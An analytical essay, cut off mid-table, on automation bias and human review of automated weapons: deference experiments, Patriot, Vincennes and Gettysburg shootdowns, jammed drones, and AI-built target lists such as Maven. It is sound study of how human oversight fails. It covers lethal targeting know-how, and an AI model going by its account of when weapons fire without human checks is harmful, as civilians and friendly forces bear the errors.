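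People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The chance of changing an answer after advice from the algorithm was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent in the middle of the range, and 16 per cent at the top. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and a claim of extensive testing raised it by 1.7. These figures count good and bad changes together, so a lower rate is not always better. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone that unsure has good reason to listen to an adviser.

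In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer by looking carefully, cadets switched to the wrong answer after 8.3 per cent of the algorithm's wrong recommendations, compared with 18.2 per cent for the other group. Both figures are adjusted for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task.

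Cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in practice. If they did as well in the timed rounds, they started with the right answer in 77 per cent of the cases where the machine was wrong. They gave up a right answer in about 8 per cent of all the cases where the machine was wrong, so they caught about 69 per cent of its errors. Counting only the changed answers as misses would give 92 per cent, but errors also got through when a cadet had already made the same mistake as the machine. The same calculation gives about 34 per cent for the comparison group.

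Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of trials, about the same as the comparison group. This figure probably exaggerates the cadets' distrust. It is a share of 516 trials, roughly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any advice from the algorithm, so it seems to include rounds where a cadet already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change.

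### Whether to fire

People deferred much more in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The 135 students saw eight aerial photographs, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, for about two-thirds of a second each. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The students said which symbol they remembered, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said at the start that it could be wrong, and its opinions were random.

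The students reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed, and almost never reconsidered when it agreed. Their first answers were 72 per cent accurate, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent after disagreement. Holbrook and colleagues repeated the test online with 423 American adults, who reversed their answers in 67 per cent of disagreements. It made little difference whether the adviser looked like a person or was a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. In both experiments, people were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, which offers some protection against false positives.

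Trainee officers in Australia, by contrast, mostly ignored the machine in a 2024 study by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. The 81 trainees acted as gunners protecting a patrol from 500 metres away. They watched film clips in which a stranger produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone. On-screen labels imitating the output of recognition software were correct, incorrect or absent. In clear footage, trainees made the right decision 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with none and 75.9 per cent with incorrect ones, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

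The researchers then blurred the footage for a second group, expecting the labels to matter more. Participants were most accurate with incorrect labels, at 72.2 per cent, compared with 69.4 per cent with correct ones. Only 27 people took part in this round, so the result is probably due to chance.

Ignoring the labels did not always protect the stranger. In the researchers' model, when a stranger in military clothing had an incorrect label, the chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent if he carried a rifle but 32 per cent if he carried an unusually shaped camera. Trainees would therefore have shot the harmless person with the camera about two times in three. Correct labels had no measurable effect either. The paper's conclusion that trainees tended to hesitate before firing is hard to reconcile with the results for the camera.

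*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, used a much larger military sample. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

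This study is the best evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. However, it compares trust in two sources and does not measure how often people catch errors. A group could approve fewer targets from the software than from the analysts and still approve many bad ones.

Advice can also change how a reviewer weighs soldiers' lives against civilians'. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with an assistant, a robot for 41 of them and a human for the rest. The cadets then faced a dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 cadets changed their answers in that direction. The robot and the human had almost equal influence.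 When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed their answers again.

In the firing rule, such advice changes L and M instead of p. A reviewer might identify everyone in a picture correctly and still approve a strike they would have refused an hour earlier. But there was no control group of cadets who answered again without advice, so some of the change in answers may have come from being asked the same question repeatedly.

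### How many errors people caught

The Australian rates in the table below show how often people decided correctly when the label was wrong. The upper limits for Holbrook and colleagues are calculated as if people were right every time they overruled the robot.

| Participants | Machine's errors caught |
|---|---|
| Australian trainees, clear footage | 76% |
| Australian trainees, blurred footage | 72% |
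| West Point cadets | About 69% |
| Young adults on the same aircraft test | About 34% |
| Students advised by a random robot | At most about 42% |
| Online adults advised by a random robot | At most about 33% |
| Needed in the worked example | About 96% |

These rates combine false alarms with missed threats, so they are only a rough guide to how many wrong strikes a reviewer would prevent. Suppose a reviewer caught 76 per cent of the false alarms in the worked example and rejected no correct ones. About 12 of the 49 wrong strikes would go ahead, and 60 per cent of approved alarms would mark true targets. The total penalty would fall from 443 to about 110. A reviewer who caught 92 per cent would let through 4 wrong strikes, for a penalty of 38. Both penalties are still higher than the 20 that a drone would incur if it never fired.

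Reviewers who look at the same picture as the machine and would have misread it themselves will rarely catch the error, so their own accuracy limits what review can achieve. The trainees and cadets were right about 70 to 80 per cent of the time on their own, so they could not have reached a 96 per cent catch rate even if they had resisted every piece of bad advice.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments disagree in large part because some let people see more for themselves than others did. The Australian trainees could watch the stranger's hands for several seconds, and they were usually sure of their decisions even when they were wrong. The students had to rely on a fading memory of a symbol. Those who kept their first answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made the task hard enough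 to produce this doubt.

The trainees could also notice mistakes, and many reported that they stopped trusting the labels after seeing one that was plainly wrong. The students, however, never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they could keep trusting a robot that guessed at random. An officer who approves a strike on a distant building may be in a similar position to the students, since reliable news of who was inside can take weeks to arrive.

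It is also unclear how much of this deference is specific to machines. The Israeli personnel preferred human analysts, while Tossell and colleagues' cadets followed a robot and a person about equally. In the nine-country survey, people listened most to a human analyst when the adviser was described as well tested, but preferred the algorithm when the adviser was not. Holbrook and colleagues did not test a human adviser, so their participants might have deferred just as much to a confident stranger.

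### What has helped

The West Point results suggest that training reduces automation bias, but they do not prove it. The researchers did not assign people to training at random, and the two groups took the test three years apart. Once the researchers accounted for which group a person was in, people who knew more about AI did not make fewer errors. The cadets' advantage may come from military training more generally, or from the kind of person who attends West Point.

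**Deciding before seeing the advice.** Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before the machine gives its answer, or giving the answer only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, although the task was planning healthy meals. Holbrook's own participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. Deciding first is therefore not enough when the first decision rests on weak evidence.

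**Information about reliability.** The robot told participants that it could be wrong, but this general warning had little effect. More specific information did affect the cadets, who changed their answers after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from an adviser described as well tested and 4.6 per cent from one described as still in testing. The comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-placed trust, although the advisers' accuracy was random and unrelated to their descriptions. People benefit from paying attention to reported reliability only if the report is true. A program as overconfident as the one the Air Force tested would mislead them badly. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend testing displays that show the software's confidence in each label.

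**Explanations.** In the Israeli study, giving participants more detail removed the gap between the software and the human analysts, and the abstract reports that participants evaluated the advice more thoughtfully. Removing the gap is an improvement if the software was right, but not if it made participants more willing to approve a bad target. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding increased misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. The designs that worked best made people verify the answer independently.

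**More time.** Holbrook and colleagues let participants look at the final photograph for as long as they liked, but the symbol was no longer visible, so they could not check it again. Extra time is more useful when a reviewer can use it to get new information, such as a view from another angle or the date of a database entry. Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds both shortened viewing times and hid the aircraft more heavily, so they do not isolate the effect of time pressure.

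### From the screen to the command post

Volunteers work in short sessions with imaginary consequences. The Australian clips lasted about 20 seconds each, while real operations can continue for hours. Some trainees found the clips slow, and several complained mainly about a lack of urgency, whereas officers in real operations are under pressure to act quickly. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that pressure for new targets grows in every conflict as the original list runs out, and the question becomes "how fast can you generate targets?"

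The volume of work is also far greater than in the experiments. Shereshevsky's illustration compares a human-led process that identifies 100 targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 in a day. People in the experiments judged about a dozen cases, so the results provide little evidence of how carefully someone would check the fiftieth target of the day, or one approved in 20 seconds, as some reports from Gaza describe.

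Errors were unusually common in the experiments. Holbrook's robot was no more accurate than chance, and half of the labels the Australian trainees saw were wrong. If a fielded system is right 99 times in 100, its reviewers may go a whole shift without seeing a mistake, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that they will check less carefully as a result. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how alert people would be to a rare error.

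The aircraft test also left out errors of omission, because participants could not correct anything until they had received advice, and it could not test for the problem Talbert describes in *The Triage Trap* (2026), that some options never reach the commander.

An organisation can also make its staff rely too much on a machine. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who wrote those procedures are at fault. An experiment on individual volunteers would not detect this problem, and better training for operators would not fix it.

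A command post, however, has resources that the volunteers lacked. Staff can question an analyst, call for another sensor or bring in a specialist. *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, published in The War Zone, describes US Air Force tests in which AI produced more attack plans than human teams, and produced them faster, but not all of them were workable. One kind of mistake was to choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Anyone with a weather report from a source other than the AI software could catch that mistake, however persuasive the plan looked.

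## The record of weapons that fire without a fresh human decision

For decades, armed forces have used weapons that can fire without a fresh human decision, mainly in air defence. The goal there is usually clear, because hardly anyone disputes that a crew should destroy a missile heading for the people it protects, but the data are sometimes wrong. When crews have shot down friendly aircraft or an airliner, investigators have often had recordings and witnesses, so these accidents show in unusual detail how a bad classification leads to a launch.

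### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its computer classifies each track (an object the radar is following) partly by how the object flies and partly by identification friend or foe (IFF). IFF equipment sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft, and a working transponder on a friendly aircraft sends the right reply.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of operating the Patriot missile system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator has few other ways to influence what it does. Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

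Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army ran briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was built to intercept missiles at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when a needless launch would hardly have mattered. Patriot works lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft. In the terms of the firing rule, the Army used the same logic where the base rate of true targets was lower and hitting the wrong target would do much more harm.

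When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army officially instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to manage each step by hand. Hawley says that the Army came out of that war trusting automatic mode too much, then reduced its crews' training and experience. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the risks of automated air defence. A specialist who investigated the accidents of 2003 told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

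### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both of its crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the sequence:

1. The Tornado began its descent. Its flight path now met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad, because they drew on many types of missile from around the world and not on what Iraq was known to have.
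2. The battery sent an IFF signal and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, and nothing in the cockpit alerted the crew.
3. A symbol appeared on the battery's display, indicating an anti-radiation missile coming directly at it. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide.
4. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

A person launched this missile, and the crew could have refused, but their approval added very little to the computer's classification. Almost everything they knew about the track came from the machine. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board of inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft without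 a working transponder. Their training had also taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it once its path changed. But the crew could not tell whether the track was a real missile, and if it had been, waiting would have been dangerous.

Patriot's criteria counted the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of hostility, although the Army already knew that friendly aircraft often failed to reply properly. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing according to which the share of aircraft positively identified in past exercises in the region "remains too low". The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, was puzzled that such a well-known fault had never attracted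 enough support to be fixed properly. The Tornado shootdown is a good example of premature automation, even though a person fired, because the Army had a clear rule, knew its data were unreliable, and taught crews to follow the result.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigators reached a milder verdict, that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. This is compatible with the British findings, which mostly attribute the shootdown to the procedures.

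### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. Patriot units left the system in automatic mode but switched their launchers to standby, so none could fire until somebody returned it to "ready".

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference then produced a false track, which the computer classified as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the ballistic missile should have been, it switched on its seeker. A US Navy F/A-18 was there instead, and the interceptor hit it and killed the pilot.

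Lewis's *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018), a report for the research organisation CNA, gives a different account, in which the system recommended a target and an operator approved it despite having information that it was not a missile. If Lewis is right, this was automation bias. In Hawley's account, the officer unknowingly gave an order to fire, so a precaution that seemed to add a human decision had in practice removed one. Hawley's account is more detailed, and he worked on the Army's study of how its crews had performed.

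An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, saying there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the interceptor. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar was tracking it. The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reports that the shot disabled the battery but injured no one. Philip Coyle, a former Defense Department official, told the newspaper that the pilot may have mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one.

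### How good or bad the 2003 figures are

Patriot also did what the Army had bought it to do. The Defense Science Board found that its crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot protected. Eight engagements clearly succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* adds that Patriot units held fire on six other missiles because of where they would land.

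| Patriot's classification | Iraqi missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 9 | 1 (F/A-18) |
| Anti-radiation missile | None reported | 1 (Tornado) |

Friendly aircraft therefore made up 2 of 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only about one in 20,000. Friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, so even a very rare error accounted for a large share of engagements. With the same nine enemy missiles, Patriot's error rate would have had to fall to about one in 450,000 sorties for friendly aircraft to make up only 1 per cent of engagements.

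With nine correct engagements and two wrong ones, Patriot's launches did more good than harm if shooting down a friendly aircraft was less than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. One can argue that it was, since a missile could have landed on a crowded base, and planners feared chemical warheads. However, firing at targets classified as ballistic missiles stopped all nine missiles, while firing at targets classified as anti-radiation missiles stopped none and killed two people. Nobody could have been sure in advance that Iraq would launch no anti-radiation missiles, but since it launched none in this war, tighter criteria for that classification would not have let any through.

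The Defense Science Board decided that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. It recommended giving operators more control. The Army's briefing went further. It advised crews to run the system manually and urged them to avoid "autonomous fire units", which seems to mean batteries working without a link to headquarters, as the battery in Kuwait had been.

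Taking authority away from the machine also created a risk. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask, so Hawley thinks the order removed Patriot from combat. Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction could have done.

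The Army has since added more checks before a launch and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still too short and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

### The Vincennes

The American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing 290 people (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). In this case the data were largely right, but people misread them.

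The ship had Aegis, a system that combines radar, displays and weapons control. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis tracked the airliner accurately but could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to do that. Kahn and colleagues, by contrast, wrote that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

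The airliner took off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used, 27 minutes after any scheduled departure. A sailor then picked up a single IFF reading that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. It may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had to adjust the range setting by hand to follow a target. The reading never reappeared, but several crew members were now convinced they were tracking an F-14. The aircraft did not answer their radio warnings.

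In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, another sailor reported that the aircraft was descending, although his display would have shown it climbing steadily. A senior officer passed the report to the captain without checking his own display. The captain had less than a minute to make the final decision, while fighting Iranian gunboats with one of his guns out of action. Medical experts who advised the investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure what is happening rejects information that does not fit.

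The ship's systems may have contributed. *The Vicennes incident* examines whether the crew confused the airliner with another aircraft after a mix-up between their computer-assigned track numbers. If so, someone could have read a correct altitude for the wrong aircraft.

Software that took the altitude straight from the radar would not have reported a descent, but it might still have fired. The commanders who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it probably did not decide the outcome, because the aircraft was coming straight at the ship from a military airfield and had not answered any warnings. Crews in the region also had guidance to treat every track that originated in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and software following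 that guidance would have started from the same assumption even with the correct altitude.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that the alarm was false and did not report an attack. Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors about the alarm.

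An account held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, quotes Petrov's reasoning: "When people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles." This is a sound way to weigh evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Petrov first thought a real attack and a false alarm equally likely. If a real attack would start with so few missiles one time in 100, and a false alarm would show so few half the time, the chance that the attack was real falls to about 2 per cent.

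Petrov also had advantages that the Patriot crew lacked. He knew that the satellite system was new and not fully reliable. Ground radar gave him a second source of data, and it showed no missiles. He had minutes instead of seconds to decide, because the supposed missiles were still about 23 minutes from landing.

His reasoning would have failed in an American false alarm that the Arms Control Association describes. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way, which is what a real attack might look like. He was a minute away from calling Carter to recommend retaliation when he learned that software for simulating an attack had somehow fed into the live warning system. Good judgment was not enough, and people who could check the data had to correct the error.

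### Drones that lose their link

Jamming can leave a small drone as isolated as the battery in Kuwait. A pilot normally steers by watching live video and sending corrections by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals and works best at close range, so a defender will put it near what it protects. The link is therefore most likely to fail just before impact. If a drone flying at 30 metres a second loses contact 600 metres from a truck, it flies for 20 seconds without a pilot, and a truck moving at 10 metres a second covers 200 metres in that time.

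Terminal guidance is meant to let a drone reach its target after it loses the link to its pilot. The pilot marks a target, such as a truck, on the screen while the link still works. The software then finds the same object in each new video frame and steers to keep it in the centre. Both Russia and Ukraine have reason to want this, because each side's jamming makes the other's piloted drones less useful.

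How much terminal guidance helps depends on how often the link fails. As an invented example, suppose jamming cuts the link on 60 of 100 flights, and drones hit 70 per cent of the time with a working link and 5 per cent without one. Then 31 will hit. If terminal guidance raises the hit rate without a link to 60 per cent, 64 will hit. In this example, guidance more than doubles the number of hits, though the software never chooses a target. A hit rate measures whether drones reached the marked object, not whether the object was a lawful target or whether a civilian had walked up to it in the last 20 seconds.

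Choosing a target is a harder task, and Ukrainian developers have been cautious about it. Matviyuk, the director of Aero Center, told Military Times that he estimates automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reprinted as *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*). He said an operator always orders the final strike, to keep civilians from being hit. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said the same.

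Matviyuk keeps a human operator because the software might attack something it should have left alone. Missed targets make a weapon less useful but do not endanger civilians. If they were the only problem, a company could let its drones attack the targets they recognised and leave the rest to pilots. Matviyuk still wants to reduce the operator's role, and his company is working on more autonomy.

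Some Russian drones have done more than hold a course to a marked target. In Moffett's account of the July 2026 strike on Zaporizhzhia, drones without a link were selecting objects of a type that people had chosen beforehand. One strike does not show how common such drones had become by late 2026, but it shows that not everyone was waiting for reliable data before removing the operator.

### The case for automating sooner

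Speed is the best argument for automating sooner. If ten missiles arrive over two minutes and a crew needs 30 seconds to check each one, the crew can check only four, and the other six will arrive unchecked. Hawley has criticised the Army's use of Patriot for years, but he accepts that a highly automated defence is clearly necessary against a large missile attack. He also warns that operators who trust the machine too little may stop it from firing when it should.

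In the 2003 war, crews faced nine missiles in 30 days, about one every three days, with a system set up for dozens at once. The record therefore supports having an automatic mode for heavy attacks more than it supports leaving that mode on. Switching between modes is also dangerous, since the F/A-18 was shot down amid confusion between "ready" and "fire". A force that relies on switching has to train crews until they always know which mode the system is in.

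Another argument is that people shoot badly when they are tired or frightened. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army's study of Patriot crews, described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People also shoot down friendly aircraft when no automatic mode is involved. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter probably shot down American F-15Es on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived.

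Automation should prevent errors caused by panic, such as the Vincennes crew's mistaken belief that the airliner was descending. It helps less when information is missing or the criteria for firing are too broad. The Tornado's transponder signal would have been missing whether a person or a machine decided to fire. Hawley adds that automation can make human error worse, because people are poor at watching a reliable system for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. He argues that if the crew isn't trained to intervene, the system is fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules require.

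A third reason to automate is that drones can lose their radio link. If they always turned back when jammed, any enemy with a jammer could easily stop them. But the Tornado shootdown is evidence of the danger ARI describes, because the poor connection that left the battery to act alone also cut it off from information that might have corrected its mistake. The risk is smaller if a person has marked the target and the drone has only seconds left to fly, and it grows with the time and distance over which the drone searches on its own.

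Finally, machines can replace soldiers in dangerous positions. Lewis discusses the ethicists Simpson and Müller, who argue that a force should not protect its soldiers by putting civilians at greater risk. They consider an autonomous weapon acceptable if it endangers civilians less than a human soldier would in the same setting. This standard is fair and does not require perfection. The air-defence record cannot show whether a weapon meets it, because the Patriot shootdowns killed the coalition's own aircrew and there are no figures on what soldiers would have done in the machine's place.

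### Missile defence at sea

Defending a ship from missiles is one of the most widely accepted uses of automation. The firing rule is easier to satisfy on open water, where few harmless objects fly fast and low towards a warship. There may also be no time for a person to decide. The review of the Vincennes investigation gave the flight time of the Silkworm, an anti-ship missile that Iran could fire from land, as "a matter of seconds".

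Lewis likewise argues that the technology to tell targets apart already exists in some kinds of air defence, because certain weapons move unlike anything else. A hypersonic missile, for example, is easy to tell from an airliner. A force should certify an automated weapon only for settings where it can make such distinctions. But many anti-ship cruise missiles fly at about the speed of a jet, and a carrier has friendly jets around it for much of the day.

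In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two of the Navy's own F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two aircrew ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

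People decided to fire, but they relied on poor data. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and had tagged the two jets "unknown". They also assumed that the ship's IFF and Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, were working. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that IFF had failed and the crew on duty did not know. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its equipment.

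Replacing the captain with software would not have fixed any of this, because an automatic system that received the same inputs would also have had two unidentified fast objects approaching a carrier. Software could have helped by checking whether IFF was working and lowering its confidence when it was not. The Navy found that the IFF fault affected other ships, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting problems in Aegis.

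The crew also performed badly with the information they did have. Investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain. The officer overseeing the battle gave no order to stop until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, so the crews had little practice working together. The accident supports the argument that people under pressure make bad decisions about when to shoot. It also shows that sea-based missile defence is safe to automate only when the ship knows where friendly aircraft are.

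### The CNA report of 2018 and what followed

Lewis examined four common fears about AI in war: that it will destroy humanity, that autonomous weapons are already unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for what they do, and that they cannot tell civilians from fighters. He concluded that these problems posed little operational risk, which he measured by outcomes such as civilian casualties and friendly fire. He argued that people who held these fears either assumed technology that did not exist or ignored the planning, rules, testing and chain of command that surround every use of force.

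This claim is a narrow one. Lewis also wrote that military AI carries "serious and immediate risks", including mistaken attacks on civilians and friendly forces. He listed several causes. People have fewer chances to notice and correct a misunderstanding when a weapon is out of contact, and there may be no operator to override it when its information conflicts. Standard tests suit systems that follow fixed rules, but a learning system may change after testing. Crews may also trust their equipment too much, and he gave the F/A-18 as an example.

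The Gettysburg accident fits that list well, since it involved poor connections, untested assumptions and misplaced trust in equipment rather than a rogue machine. The strike in Zaporizhzhia also fits, because nobody could call off the drone once it had gone off course.

Two of the assumptions behind Lewis's reassurance have held up less well. He treated general AI as science fiction for the near future, citing an estimate that it was 50 to 250 years away. Today's language models meet his definition of general AI, a system that can perform a range of cognitive functions on a wide variety of inputs, and the US military used one of them, Claude, in its targeting platform in 2026. This removes his main reason for setting aside the apocalyptic fears, though it does not prove them right.

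He also assumed that military institutions would catch the technology's errors. He pointed to Afghanistan, where commanders reduced civilian casualties by moving difficult decisions to the planning stage, so that soldiers had fewer to make under pressure. Such work needs staff, but according to the article reprinted in *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, the Pentagon cut the workforce of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 per cent in early 2026, and reduced Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

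### Gaps in the record

These conclusions rest on a handful of accidents over about 40 years. By the usual statistical methods, two wrong engagements out of 11 are compatible with a long-run error rate anywhere between 2 and 52 per cent.

Secrecy also limits the available evidence. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified. The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions about the Gettysburg, including the penalties. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, according to press coverage collected by the AI Incident Database. Even investigators with full access could not always explain what had happened, and the Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

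There is also no general count of correct decisions by automated weapons. Central Command reported how many Iraqi missiles Patriot destroyed in 2003, but had not announced how many interceptors the system fired. Correct decisions to hold fire are even harder to count. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, nearly all of which passed without incident. Near misses are rarely recorded. Hawley heard reports of close calls in the 1991 war, but they remained anecdotal.

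The most closely studied accidents are also unusual because the victims' own governments could investigate them. When Patriot missiles killed British and American aircrew, those governments wanted to know why and had access to the crews who fired. For the Tornado, they also had a flight recorder. A drone that attacks after losing its link normally destroys its camera on impact and sends back no pictures of what it hit. If it kills a farmer behind enemy lines, the force that launched it may never learn of the mistake.

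## Target lists made with AI in Somalia, Syria, Gaza and Iran

Armed forces compile target lists over hours, weeks or even years, whereas air-defence crews decide in seconds. Humans reportedly approved the strikes described here, so none meets the strict definition of premature automation. They are borderline cases because software helped determine which people and places came up for approval, and how quickly.

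### How software produces a target list

Maven combines two technologies, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm. Computer vision marks vehicles, people and buildings in drone and satellite images. The Maven Smart System then shows those detections on one screen with radar, written reports and other data. Google did the early work but withdrew in 2018 after protests over its role in AI targeting, and Palantir took over.

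A target list takes shape in roughly four steps:

1. The software collects images, radar tracks, reports and existing databases in one place.
2. It produces candidates. A moving vehicle becomes a candidate when computer vision detects it, whereas a fixed site is usually in a database already.
3. It helps staff rank the candidates and suggests how to strike each one, taking account of fuel and available munitions.
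4. Staff and lawyers check the proposals, and a commander approves or rejects them.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that staff can do much of this by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Accounts differ on what the language model Claude contributes. Albergotti reports that it scans and summarises documents, while The Decoder reports that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Defense One (2026) cautions that Claude is only one part of Maven. The figure of 1,000 targets therefore probably describes Maven's output better than Claude's.

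The main danger with moving targets is a recognition error, such as mistaking a tractor for a troop carrier, while the main danger with fixed sites is a wrong entry in the database.

When software proposes targets faster, reviewers have less time to check each one, even if the approval rules stay the same. For example, ten reviewers working eight hours each could spend two hours on each of 40 candidate targets, but less than five minutes on each of 1,000. In five minutes, a reviewer can still refuse a target but will seldom learn anything about it that the software has not already shown.

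### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase that housed American special forces. By then the United States had been fighting a covert campaign in the country for more than a decade, mostly against the armed group al-Shabaab. Nobody outside the military knows which later strikes used Maven, so Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before it arrived with those for the two years after. The Intercept published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

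Airwars builds its records from military statements, Somali news reports, photographs, videos and social media. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is calculated from them.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
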